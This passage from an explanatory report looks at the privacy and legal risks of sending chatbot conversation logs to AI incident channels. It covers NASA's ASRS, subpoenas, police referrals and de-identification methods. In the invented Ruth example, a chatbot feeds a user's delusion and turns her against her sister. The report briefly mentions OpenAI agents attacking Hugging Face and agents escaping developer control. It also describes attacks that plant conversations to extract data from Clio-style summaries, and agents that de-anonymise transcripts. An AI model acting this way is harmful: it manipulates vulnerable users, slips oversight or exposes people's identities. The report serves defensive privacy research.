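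Without the panel, none of the ten students anonymised anything, and eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy. With it, three anonymised everything it flagged, five anonymised some items, one sent everything unchanged, and one hardly used the chatbot. This is a large change, but every student worked without the panel first, so familiarity with the tasks may have contributed. The details also belonged to invented people, and the students might have treated their own differently.

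The results are less encouraging for details that software misses. The panel was designed not to list some sensitive information, such as health and financial details, and came with a note that the list might be incomplete. Only one student searched for more. Four others noticed details such as a bank account number, or realised there might be more, but did nothing.

Hadi Nezhad and colleagues do not report separately how often students caught indirect identifiers, which identify someone only in combination. The students' comments suggest that some understood these better than others. One student recognised that a combination of details is riskier than any one of them. Another left the name out of an insurance document and thought that was enough. Ruth could make the same mistake by deleting her own name and her sister's but leaving in the freight company, the town and the dates.

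Reassurance can also make people less careful. One student stopped anonymising after he opted out of model training and switched off the chatbot's memory. A reporting channel that promises to remove identifiers might have the same effect, so it should tell people what its software is likely to miss. It should also ask specifically about other people, because one student admitted to being more careful with her own details than with someone else's.

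At least a week after using the panel, all ten students mentioned masking details as a way to protect themselves, up from three before the study. But the number who described sensitive information as something that could be linked to a person's identity fell from five to three, according to Hadi Nezhad and colleagues. The students may have just chosen different words the second time. The numbers are small, but nothing in them suggests that using the panel taught students to look for combinations of clues.

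The most useful feature for a report may be the option to make a detail more general. In an earlier study of Rescriber, a similar tool, people tended to keep a vaguer version of a detail when the chatbot needed the context and delete the detail when it didn't. Instead of deleting whole messages, Ruth could change her sister's name to "my sister" and the company's name to "my employer", and an investigator would still understand the conversation.

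### Leaks and trust

Several incidents have given users good reason to hesitate when asked for their conversations. In 2023, private conversations with Google's Bard, now called Gemini, appeared in search results because of its sharing feature. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 files of private chat logs and other data through an unprotected cloud system. In August 2025, researchers found that Google Search was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had accidentally shared, some containing passport numbers, medical records and employment histories.

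Conversations can also leak even if the user never uses a sharing feature. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a browser extension with millions of users, was collecting its users' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. A redaction tool that runs in the browser needs some of the same access to the page, so a reporting channel that offers one has to persuade people that the tool is safe. The channel could avoid this problem by offering a tool that works on a downloaded file instead.

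The search listings also make it harder to use shared links as proof that a log is genuine. An intermediary that asks Ruth for a shared link should show her how to keep the conversation out of search results.

It is unknown whether such incidents reduce sharing. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million posts on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that users became more aware of privacy, and posted more about it, after security incidents and some new features. The analysis did not measure whether they confided less in the chatbot or refused to give their conversations to researchers. None of the donation projects described here compared its completion rate before and after a leak.

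## Who can obtain a report: confidentiality promises, courts and police

Courts and police can obtain a transcript even from a recipient that promised to keep it confidential and made none of the mistakes that usually cause leaks. US aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century, relying more on deleting the reporter's name early than on promises.

### How NASA handles a pilot's report

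In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, only people inside United heard about it. The FAA, the aviation regulator, started a reporting programme the next year and handed the reports to NASA in April 1976. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* calls NASA an "honest broker" in this role. The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA pays for its director, which NASA (2016) presents as a way to secure independence and confidentiality.

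Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and nobody is hurt. The report goes through these steps:

1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name, address and phone numbers.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine reports of the same event into one record.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot to clarify something.
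4. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report, and deletes the name, address and time stamp from its own files.
5. Staff remove other identifying details, check the coding and add the record to a public database.
6. NASA destroys the original report, including any electronic copy.

If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA can send a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it. NASA had issued 7,436 of these alerts by the end of 2023.

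The form, as reproduced by NASA (2021), promises "complete reporter anonymity", but the report is confidential until the fourth step and anonymous only afterwards. During the first few days or weeks, someone could in principle demand the pilot's name from NASA. After that, NASA no longer has the name. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Staff can match duplicates and ask questions before they return the strip, because they still have the names. They can't ask anything after they return it, so an AI channel that copied this process would still need a receipt code for later questions.

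The ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA warns that nobody has corroborated the reports and that they can't show how common a problem is. At most, they give a minimum for how often it happens. The number of reports also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

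### What the FAA offers in return

Pilots have a practical reason to report. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years
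- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot should have noticed it

The returned strip provides that proof. A separate federal rule stops the FAA from using the report itself to discipline the pilot, and NASA promises not to provide it for that purpose. The rule doesn't restrict private litigants, so the pilot's main protection against them is that NASA has deleted the name.

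The form tells people in capital letters not to report accidents or criminal activities. Anyone who does so anyway loses the protection. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the programme's rules, says NASA refers such reports to the authorities without de-identifying them first.

These exclusions limit the ASRS as a model for AI. In aviation, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage, so the immunity mostly covers close calls. The people running an AI channel would also want reports of cases in which someone was harmed, including Ruth's. Immunity would do little for her, because she has no licence to lose.

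It is also harder to keep admissions of crimes out of a transcript. The pilot writes a new account for NASA and can leave out anything that sounds like a crime, but Ruth would be sending an existing log and may not remember everything in it. She might have told the chatbot in week four that she had copied files from her manager's computer. A warning not to report crimes would help her only if she reread five weeks of messages before sending them.

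### Privileges for patient safety and research

Two US laws go further than the aviation rules by restricting what courts can demand. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 covers reports that hospitals and other healthcare providers send voluntarily to a registered patient safety organisation. The law makes these reports privileged, meaning that the holder can refuse to produce them in most lawsuits and official proceedings, and exempts them from public records requests.

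The privilege protects the analysis of an error but not the original evidence. A hospital can withhold the report in which a nurse explains how the wrong dose reached a patient, but the patient's medical record stays available to the court. A judge can also order privileged material disclosed for a criminal case after examining it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere. If a similar law covered AI incidents, investigators' notes on Ruth's case would probably be protected, while her log would count as an original record.

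Certificates of confidentiality come closer to what Ruth needs. They forbid researchers from disclosing in legal proceedings a participant's name or other identifiable, sensitive information without the participant's consent. Since 2017 the US National Institutes of Health has issued them automatically for research it funds that collects such information. Other health researchers can apply for one. The protection does not expire, and it covers copies of the data that researchers share.

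A certificate would not protect the copy on Ruth's laptop or the one on the AI company's servers. Researchers must still report what the law requires, such as child abuse in many states. An incident database would also have to show that it was doing research. A university study of chatbot delusions could probably show this, but a complaints service that occasionally shares data with academics would find it harder.

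### Who could demand Ruth's log

Without such a certificate, a private promise of confidentiality does not normally override a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Ruth's exposure depends on where the copies are.

| Who holds a copy | How others might obtain it | What could prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Discovery in her own lawsuit, or a police search | A judge can narrow intrusive requests |
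| The AI company | A subpoena, a warrant, or an order in somebody else's lawsuit | The company can object, or may have deleted the chat |
| A private incident database | A subpoena or a warrant | Early deletion of names, or a research certificate |
| A government agency | The same routes, and a public records request | Privacy exemptions |

Suppose Ruth's employer dismisses her over the two alarming emails and she sues. The employer's lawyers could ask her for the chats, and ask a database's operator for whatever she sent it. The operator can object that the request is too broad or tell Ruth in time for her to object. Both steps cost money, which a small non-profit may not have.

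US federal courts have not created a general privilege for conversations with AI, which would protect Ruth's conversation as it would a talk with a lawyer or therapist. They have recognised a privilege for psychotherapy since 1996, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should have similar protection.

Whether a court will protect someone's AI chats from disclosure depends on the circumstances, as two rulings from February 2026 show. In *United States v. Heppner*, a man facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare material about his defence and then sent it to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that the material was not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's terms gave the man no good reason to expect confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court ruled that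 a woman representing herself in an employment case did not have to hand over her ChatGPT material, because she had prepared it for the lawsuit and sharing it with a chatbot did not amount to sharing it with her opponent.

Neither ruling would help Ruth much, because she had no lawyer and wasn't planning a lawsuit when she asked about invoice numbers. If she later used a chatbot to draft her complaint, that conversation might have protection that the first one lacks.

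### Logs in other people's lawsuits

A court order can also cover the conversations of people who have nothing to do with a dispute. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles, and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces them. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had deleted. The judge refused a user's request to join the case to protect his privacy. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

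The judge then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, partly because the conversations were de-identified and a court order limited who could see them.

A conversation like Ruth's could be in such a sample even if she had deleted it and never complained to anyone, although those safeguards are real and lawyers looking for copied newspaper articles have little reason to care about her sister. The same could happen to conversations sent to a reporting channel, so a channel that promises to delete originals after 30 days should add that a court can order it to stop deleting.

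### Public records and the people named in a log

The legal form of the organisation that receives a report affects who else can request it. Anyone may request records from a US federal agency, which can redact private details before releasing them, as the FDA does. State universities are subject to state records laws, which vary in how well they protect research data. A private non-profit organisation normally has no such duty to answer requests from the public.

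In Europe, data protection law gives rights to Ruth over her report and to the other people mentioned in the log. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health information as especially sensitive, so whoever runs the database needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent or research with safeguards, to process the log's details about her medication. Ruth can't consent on her sister's behalf.

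The GDPR also generally requires an organisation to tell people when it has obtained their data from someone else. If the database's operator followed this rule without exception, it would write to Ruth's sister, her manager and every customer on the invoices, which would reveal that Ruth had reported. The law allows exceptions, for example when contacting people would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair research, but the operator has to justify them and protect those people in other ways.

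Ruth's manager could also ask the database's operators what they hold about him and where it came from. His right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, so the operators would have a reason to withhold text that would expose Ruth, but they would still have to weigh his interests against hers. Removing third parties' names when reports arrive would reduce the number of these disputes, although the law would continue to apply as long as the database could identify people.

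Ruth would have fewer such rights in much of the United States, which has no general federal privacy law. The federal health privacy rules cover doctors, insurers and their contractors, so they would not cover a log she sent to an incident database herself. California's consumer privacy law mostly exempts non-profit organisations.

### What companies already read and pass on

Someone at the AI company may have read parts of Ruth's conversation before she reports anything. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes software that searches ChatGPT for signs of policy violations or harmful activity. Trained staff then examine the flagged conversation, the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others",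 even if the user has not stated a target, a method and a time.

OpenAI treats danger to the user differently. It said in August 2025 that, out of respect for privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. In its 2026 account, it describes offering crisis resources to adults and, in rare cases, alerting the parents of teenagers.

Other companies use human readers as well. Fortune (2025) covered contractors for Meta who saw private information that people had shared with its chatbots.

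Reviewers do not see everything. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material. One member, Sarah, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. What reviewers see also depends on what the company looks for. According to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, so Ruth's five weeks would probably have passed unnoticed then.

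On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to particular figures, such as the number of mistaken referrals.

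Police and other government bodies also approach the company themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives these figures for January to June 2026:

| Contact with authorities | Number |
|---|---|
| Government requests for account details and other non-content data | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 28 |
| Reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house | 126,597 |

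OpenAI therefore made more referrals on its own initiative in one quarter than it received requests for content in the previous six months. The periods differ, and one request can cover several accounts, but the comparison suggests that users who worry only about warrants overlook a common way for conversations to reach the police. All of these numbers except the last are tiny for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The last is much larger partly because US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find.

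### An arrest in Brazil

In one case OpenAI cites, the company alerted the FBI to a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son with ChatGPT over about two months. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police in Espírito Santo arrested the man. According to Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*, they arrested him one day before he allegedly planned to act.

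The man spent 54 days in custody before being allowed home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and, Rijo reports, argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

If the lawyer is right, investigators lacked half the evidence. A man who writes "I want to do it on Saturday" may be answering a question about his plans or continuing a story the chatbot began. In *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026), experts stress that investigators need to see the whole conversation. A reporting channel that contacts the police should therefore send enough of the exchange to show who proposed what, even though this discloses more.

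### Whether a reporting channel should act on danger

The case for acting is that a child's life matters more than confidentiality when a transcript shows that the child may die tomorrow. Waiting for certainty can also allow harm. About eight months before the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the shooter's account. The company did not alert police at the time because it had not identified an imminent and credible plan.

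Therapists have had a similar duty since 1976, when California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that they must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. It is unclear whether a court would apply the same reasoning to an incident database, which does not treat patients.

The argument against calling the police is that people stop talking when they expect it. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that do and don't require therapists to warn about dangerous patients, and estimated in 2014 that the requirement increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who voiced them. This is one study, and states differ in many other ways, but it shows that a duty meant to protect people could have the opposite effect.

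False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose a channel receives 10,000 transcripts, each from a different person, and five of those people are about to hurt someone. Software that finds four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 104 people, of whom about 100 are harmless. Careful readers can clear most of the harmless people, but they will make mistakes too. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in the middle of a delusion, and it would confirm the fears of a person who already believes in a conspiracy.

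Violent words alone are therefore a poor reason for a referral. Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 violent messages in the logs of just 19 people, and they received some of those logs long after the conversations took place. This delay is the main difference between an incident channel and a chatbot company, which can see a threat while the user is typing it. Ruth sends her log after she has recovered, so anything alarming in it is probably weeks old. An exception for imminent danger would apply to few first-hand reports, and a narrow one should deter few people if the channel explains it well.

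Reports from relatives are more likely to be urgent, because relatives may be writing during the crisis. But a channel whose staff read reports only on weekdays can't work as an emergency service. Even NASA allows its analysts five working days. The form should direct people in immediate danger to an emergency number before it asks them for anything.

### What people need to know before they send anything

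NASA puts its exclusions on the form itself, where a pilot sees them before writing. An AI channel should do the same, in words that a tired or frightened person can follow. Before Ruth uploads her log, she should know:

- who will read the original, and when staff will delete her name
- which kinds of threat would make staff contact the police, who takes that decision, and how much of the conversation they would send
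- which matters the law requires staff to report, since this varies by place
- that a court could demand the log, and whether the channel would warn her and contest the demand
- that the channel's protection does not extend to her own copy or the company's

The channel could also publish how many demands for reports it has received and how many times it has contacted the police. A count of zero would reassure people more than a general promise of privacy. The notice has to be specific, because "we may share information where appropriate" would allow almost anything, and a cautious person will assume the worst.

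Some people will read the notice and decide not to send their logs. The channel can still accept a short form from them without the log. This loses evidence, but the alternative is to collect logs from people who didn't understand the risk.

### What AI laws offer a user who reports

The AI laws that require companies to report incidents also give users a few ways to do so, with little protection for a transcript.

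**European Union.** Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since 2 August 2025. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. That duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Ordinary chatbots are not usually classed as high-risk.

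Ruth could use Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. But she would have to allege a breach, and a chatbot can harm someone without its maker breaking the law. Authorities must keep confidential information secure, but the Act's wording is largely about trade secrets and official investigations. Its whistleblower protection applies to people who learn of a breach through their work, which Ruth did not. The Act doesn't require authorities to publish individual incident reports.

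California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review these reports, but it may choose whether to review reports from the public.

The law exempts incident reports from public records requests. This exemption is the clearest confidentiality rule in any of these laws, but it does not stop a subpoena. The office must also publish anonymised, combined information every year from 2027. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that even the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

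New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) warn that the act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest. They also want reporting to cover businesses that build on a model, because the developer of a model that anyone can download may never see what it does.

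**China.** Rules in force since 15 August 2023 give users the most direct way to complain. Companies must provide a complaint channel, publish its procedure and time limits, and tell people the result. Users can also complain to the authorities. Companies must protect users' inputs and may not pass them to others illegally. However, as Wei and Heim note, the same rules require companies to report illegal content to the government. Companies must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. A person whose log contains a forbidden subject would therefore take a serious risk by drawing attention to it.

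Proposals for stronger protection mostly concern companies. GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbour" arrangements that would shield developers from some consequences if they report early and candidly. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that regulators and prosecutors could use such reports, as well as the plaintiffs' lawyers McGregor mentions. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for sharing incidents and near misses, but these cover AI agents that escape their developers' control during training and testing.

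Ruth's employer could still obtain her log under a safe harbour for developers. To prevent that, she would need a rule like the one for research participants, which applies to anyone who receives the data and also protects the other people in the conversation. Until a legislature passes one, a channel can best protect her by keeping as little identifying information about her as possible.

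## De-identifying conversations: the methods and the tests that broke them

How little a channel can keep about Ruth depends on how much it can remove from her log without destroying the evidence. Her name on the form is easy to delete. The conversation is harder, as this invented message from her third week shows:

> I've kept the books at Calder Freight in Eastmere for eleven years, and nobody else touches the invoices. On 19 March I stopped taking sertraline, 50 mg. My sister Dana says I'm ill. But last night you told me the numbers were meant for me and that she wouldn't understand.

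Her manager would recognise her from the first sentence alone. The last sentence matters most to an investigator because it reports what the chatbot told her. The date could show which version of the model gave that reply, and the medication is another possible explanation for her state of mind.

### The US health privacy rule

The best-known standard for de-identification is the US health privacy rule, issued under a 1996 law called HIPAA. An incident database that followed the rule would do so by choice. HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to satisfy the rule.

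The first, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, phone numbers, email addresses, account numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The list covers details about the patient's relatives, employers and household members too. Ruth's message would become:

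> I've kept the books at [employer] in [town] for eleven years, and nobody else touches the invoices. In 2025 I stopped taking sertraline, 50 mg. My sister [name] says I'm ill. But last night you told me the numbers were meant for me and that she wouldn't understand.

De-identification keeps the chatbot's words, the drug and the dose. It removes the exact date, so nobody can tell whether Ruth wrote before or after a model update unless the channel recorded the version first. Her manager could still recognise her as the bookkeeper of eleven years who handles the invoices alone.

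The list suits medical records better than transcripts. It doesn't require anyone to remove the names of people outside the patient's family, household and employer, so the names of the customers on Ruth's invoices could stay. An organisation can't rely on the list if it knows that the remaining details identify someone, such as a patient whose stated occupation is former president of the state university. But HHS says that having read studies of re-identification doesn't by itself count as knowing this. An organisation could therefore satisfy the list and still publish the kind of text that researchers have traced to named people.

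The second way is for an expert to determine, and document, that the risk of identification is "very small". The rule sets no numerical threshold for this. The expert considers who will receive the record and what other information they could find. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and a five-digit postcode single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the postcode single out about 0.04%. In Ruth's case, an expert might let a university researcher see "19 March" but cut "eleven years" and "nobody else touches the invoices" from a public copy. Some experts put an expiry date on their decisions because technology and the available data change.

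### Automatic masking

Few channels could apply either method by hand to a million words, so most projects use software that finds names, places and dates and replaces them with labels. Good masking software would turn Ruth's message into much the same text as the Safe Harbor list would. If the software labels everybody "[PERSON]", a reader of the full log can't tell her sister from her manager, or see that the chatbot criticised the same person for weeks. Giving each person a consistent label, such as "Person 1", solves that problem.

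How much the software misses depends heavily on the text. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested Presidio on a sample workflow for résumés. Presidio, the Microsoft program that Moore and colleagues used on their chat logs, caught 100% of the personal details, while a simpler method that searches for fixed patterns caught 88.9%. Police reports proved much harder when Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood ran several tools on 1,067 real narratives from 88 US jurisdictions for *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026).

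| Tool | Narratives that still contained at least one name |
|---|---|
| No masking | 97.8% |
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, using GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 | 2.1% |

By this measure, one missed name in 10,000 words counts as a failure, which is the right standard for a log like Ruth's. Suppose software catches 99.5% of names and her log contains 200. If the misses are independent, the chance that the software catches every name is 0.995^200, or about 37%.

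Walia and colleagues developed bc2 themselves, for Californian prosecutors who must decide on charges without knowing a suspect's race. They improved it by studying its mistakes on the same narratives, so 2.1% is probably too low. bc2 also depends on GPT-4.1, a commercial model, so a channel using it would have to send Ruth's full log to another company before removing anything.

Even perfect masking would leave clues to a person's race. Walia and colleagues estimated how well software could predict from a narrative whether the arrested person was non-white, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they simulated the complete removal of names, skin colour and mentions of race, the score fell only from 0.82 to 0.70. Also removing places and more of the physical description lowered it to 0.63.

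People also disagree about what counts as identifying. In *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), 85 participants marked what they would remove from a set of documents. They agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the details that should always be removed, but on only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on the context. "Nobody else touches the invoices" belongs to the second group. The best of the 35 models compared scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect.

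### Realistic substitutes

Instead of leaving labels, software can replace real details with invented ones of the same kind. In the altered text, Ruth keeps the books at Norland Haulage in Westbrook, stops her sertraline on 2 April and has a sister called Claire. The text reads naturally, and a real name the software missed is harder to spot among the false ones. Her job, her eleven years and the fact that she alone handles the invoices remain unless the software replaces those too.

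Substitutes can damage the evidence without leaving a visible gap. If the company updated its model on 25 March, the false date would lead an investigator to blame the wrong version. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which presents a rival tool, criticises Presidio's substitutes because they may be the wrong type and are not unique across sessions. Dana and a colleague of Ruth's could both become "Claire", and a reader would think the chatbot had turned Ruth against one person instead of two. A channel that uses substitutes should therefore say so and list which kinds of detail are false.

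### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can deal with indirect clues by making the whole message vaguer:

> I've worked in an office for many years and handle one task alone. This spring I stopped taking a prescribed medicine. A relative says I'm ill. But you told me the pattern was meant for me and that they wouldn't understand.

Ruth's manager might no longer be sure that the user is Ruth. But the drug, the dose and the date are also gone, so a doctor can't judge whether stopping that medicine might have affected her thinking. The greater danger is that the model softens the last sentence to "you suggested that the pattern might be meaningful". That would still read well, but it would remove the strongest evidence of what the chatbot did.

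Chatbots often repeat what users have told them. If the channel told the model to leave the chatbot's messages unchanged, Ruth's employer and sister would still appear in the replies.

### k-anonymity

A table is k-anonymous if each record shares its identifying attributes with at least k−1 others. Suppose a database lists Ruth as a 46-year-old female bookkeeper in Eastmere. Replacing these details with "woman, 40–49, office work" and her region might make her record match four others, so that k is 5. Someone who knows those facts about her can then only narrow the search to five records. HHS doesn't prescribe a value of k, because the right one depends on who will receive the data.

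This works for a short form because a form has few columns. Suppose a database holds 10,000 logs, and each contains ten yes-or-no facts that split people evenly. There are 1,024 possible combinations, so about ten logs share each one. With 20 such facts there are more than a million combinations, and nearly every log is unique. Ruth's five weeks of conversation contain far more than 20 facts.

To make her message k-anonymous, the channel would have to cut it until at least k logs had the same identifying details. It might be able to keep "I stopped taking my medication", but it would probably have to remove the reply about the numbers, because few other users will have discussed invoice numbers with a chatbot.

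A k-anonymous table can still reveal sensitive facts about a person. If all five women in Ruth's group had delusions, a manager who knows she is in the database learns that she had them, even without knowing which record is hers.

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, publishes no individual conversation at all. *Clio* (2024) describes four layers of protection:

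1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information.
2. The software groups similar conversations, and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Ruth's message might contribute to a group called "Seek confirmation of hidden patterns in work documents". This should remove her identifying details, but it also removes the order of events, the chatbot's words and any sign of how she fared afterwards. If only a handful of users had an experience like hers, the second layer would remove the whole group, so rare failures are among the first things lost, even when they are serious.

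In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can count topics, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a chatbot encouraging a delusion, which takes judgment. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its own rules, it omits the minimum group size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

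The four layers come with no mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed how to get past them in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations and invented medical ones that they added. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted false conversations to make the system reveal the target's disease. With Claude models running the system, the attacker correctly named the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an informed guess without the summaries. An attacker who answered only when a summary revealed the disease answered in 17% of cases and was always right. The main tests left out Clio's final check, but the researchers found such checks unreliable in separate tests.

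The attack weakened as the collection grew. It exposed 2% of the targets when the collection held 100,000 conversations and the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic regards the method as impractical, because an outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study would take place, and those conversations would have to be picked in random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher involved in a study, or someone close to one, might know enough to try. The risk would be greater for an incident database than for Anthropic, because the database might hold only 1,000 reports and anybody can submit more.

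### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a mathematical guarantee. It applies to the procedure that produces a result, such as a count, and limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result:

P(result with Ruth's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Ruth's data)

The same limit must hold with the two sides swapped, for every person and every possible result. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection.

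Suppose a database counts the logs in which a chatbot supported someone's decision to stop a medication. Ruth's log can change the count by at most one. The database adds random noise, typically of size 1/ε, to the count and publishes the result. The table shows how the published count can affect the estimate of a manager who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth's log was counted.

| ε | e^ε | Highest the manager's 50% could rise | Average error in the count |
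|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.1 |

An error of 10 matters little in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. The protection also weakens with every release because the epsilons add up, so ten counts at 0.1 each have a total epsilon of 1. It depends, too, on whether the guarantee covers a person or a single conversation. If it covers one conversation and Ruth had 30, her epsilon could be 30 times as high.

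In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. Their system groups conversations with a private algorithm and describes each group using keywords that it also selects privately. Google has since used it on real conversations in which people asked for images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) explains that the protection doesn't depend on a language model removing every private detail. Relying on a model to do this is the main weakness of Clio's approach.

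Such a system might use Ruth's message to add a little weight to keywords like "invoice" and "pattern". It could not publish her story, because differential privacy is designed to hide anything that depends on one person. It can therefore help a database publish trends but not individual cases.

### Attacks on interview transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI. The company had removed some identifying details. The interviews became the main test of whether language models with web search can re-identify people from de-identified text.

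Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, started with the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out 24 that mentioned published work, and a second searched the web for the publications. Li confirmed matches for six of the 24. Some of the matched publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. The others narrowed the search to a few co-authors. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

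Li lists harms that could follow, since some interviewees had criticised colleagues or doubted their own skills, and others had described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. When Li asked Anthropic to take the data down, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told people in the largest group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Anthropic says it may share responses from interviews since 23 March 2026 with selected researchers or journalists, in line with participants' choices.

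Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system named 11 and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. They judged nine of the names right and two wrong, but these judgments are uncertain because nobody had a list of the true names. In another test, they removed the identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The system correctly named 67% of them.

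Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tried to identify the person behind each of the 1,250 interviews. They accepted a match only if the system named the same person in at least three of four attempts, which left 43 matches. They couldn't check those against true names either, so they also built 822 artificial interviews. Each used facts about a real person who had publicly answered questions on Reddit and linked to a web page. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best systems correctly named 47% to 48% of the people behind them, and two of the five were models anyone can download.

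Web search was only part of the reason. Three models without a search tool still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Wen and Li also found that 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers from the six strongest search systems were correct. An attacker could therefore run thousands of transcripts through these systems and look only at the confident answers.

Wen and Li also used Presidio to mask the names in 143 transcripts that at least one of 12 systems had already identified. At least one system still identified 85.3% of them. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in details such as roles, projects and spans of years, which together can identify someone.

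### Why the rates differ

Most of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the transcripts.

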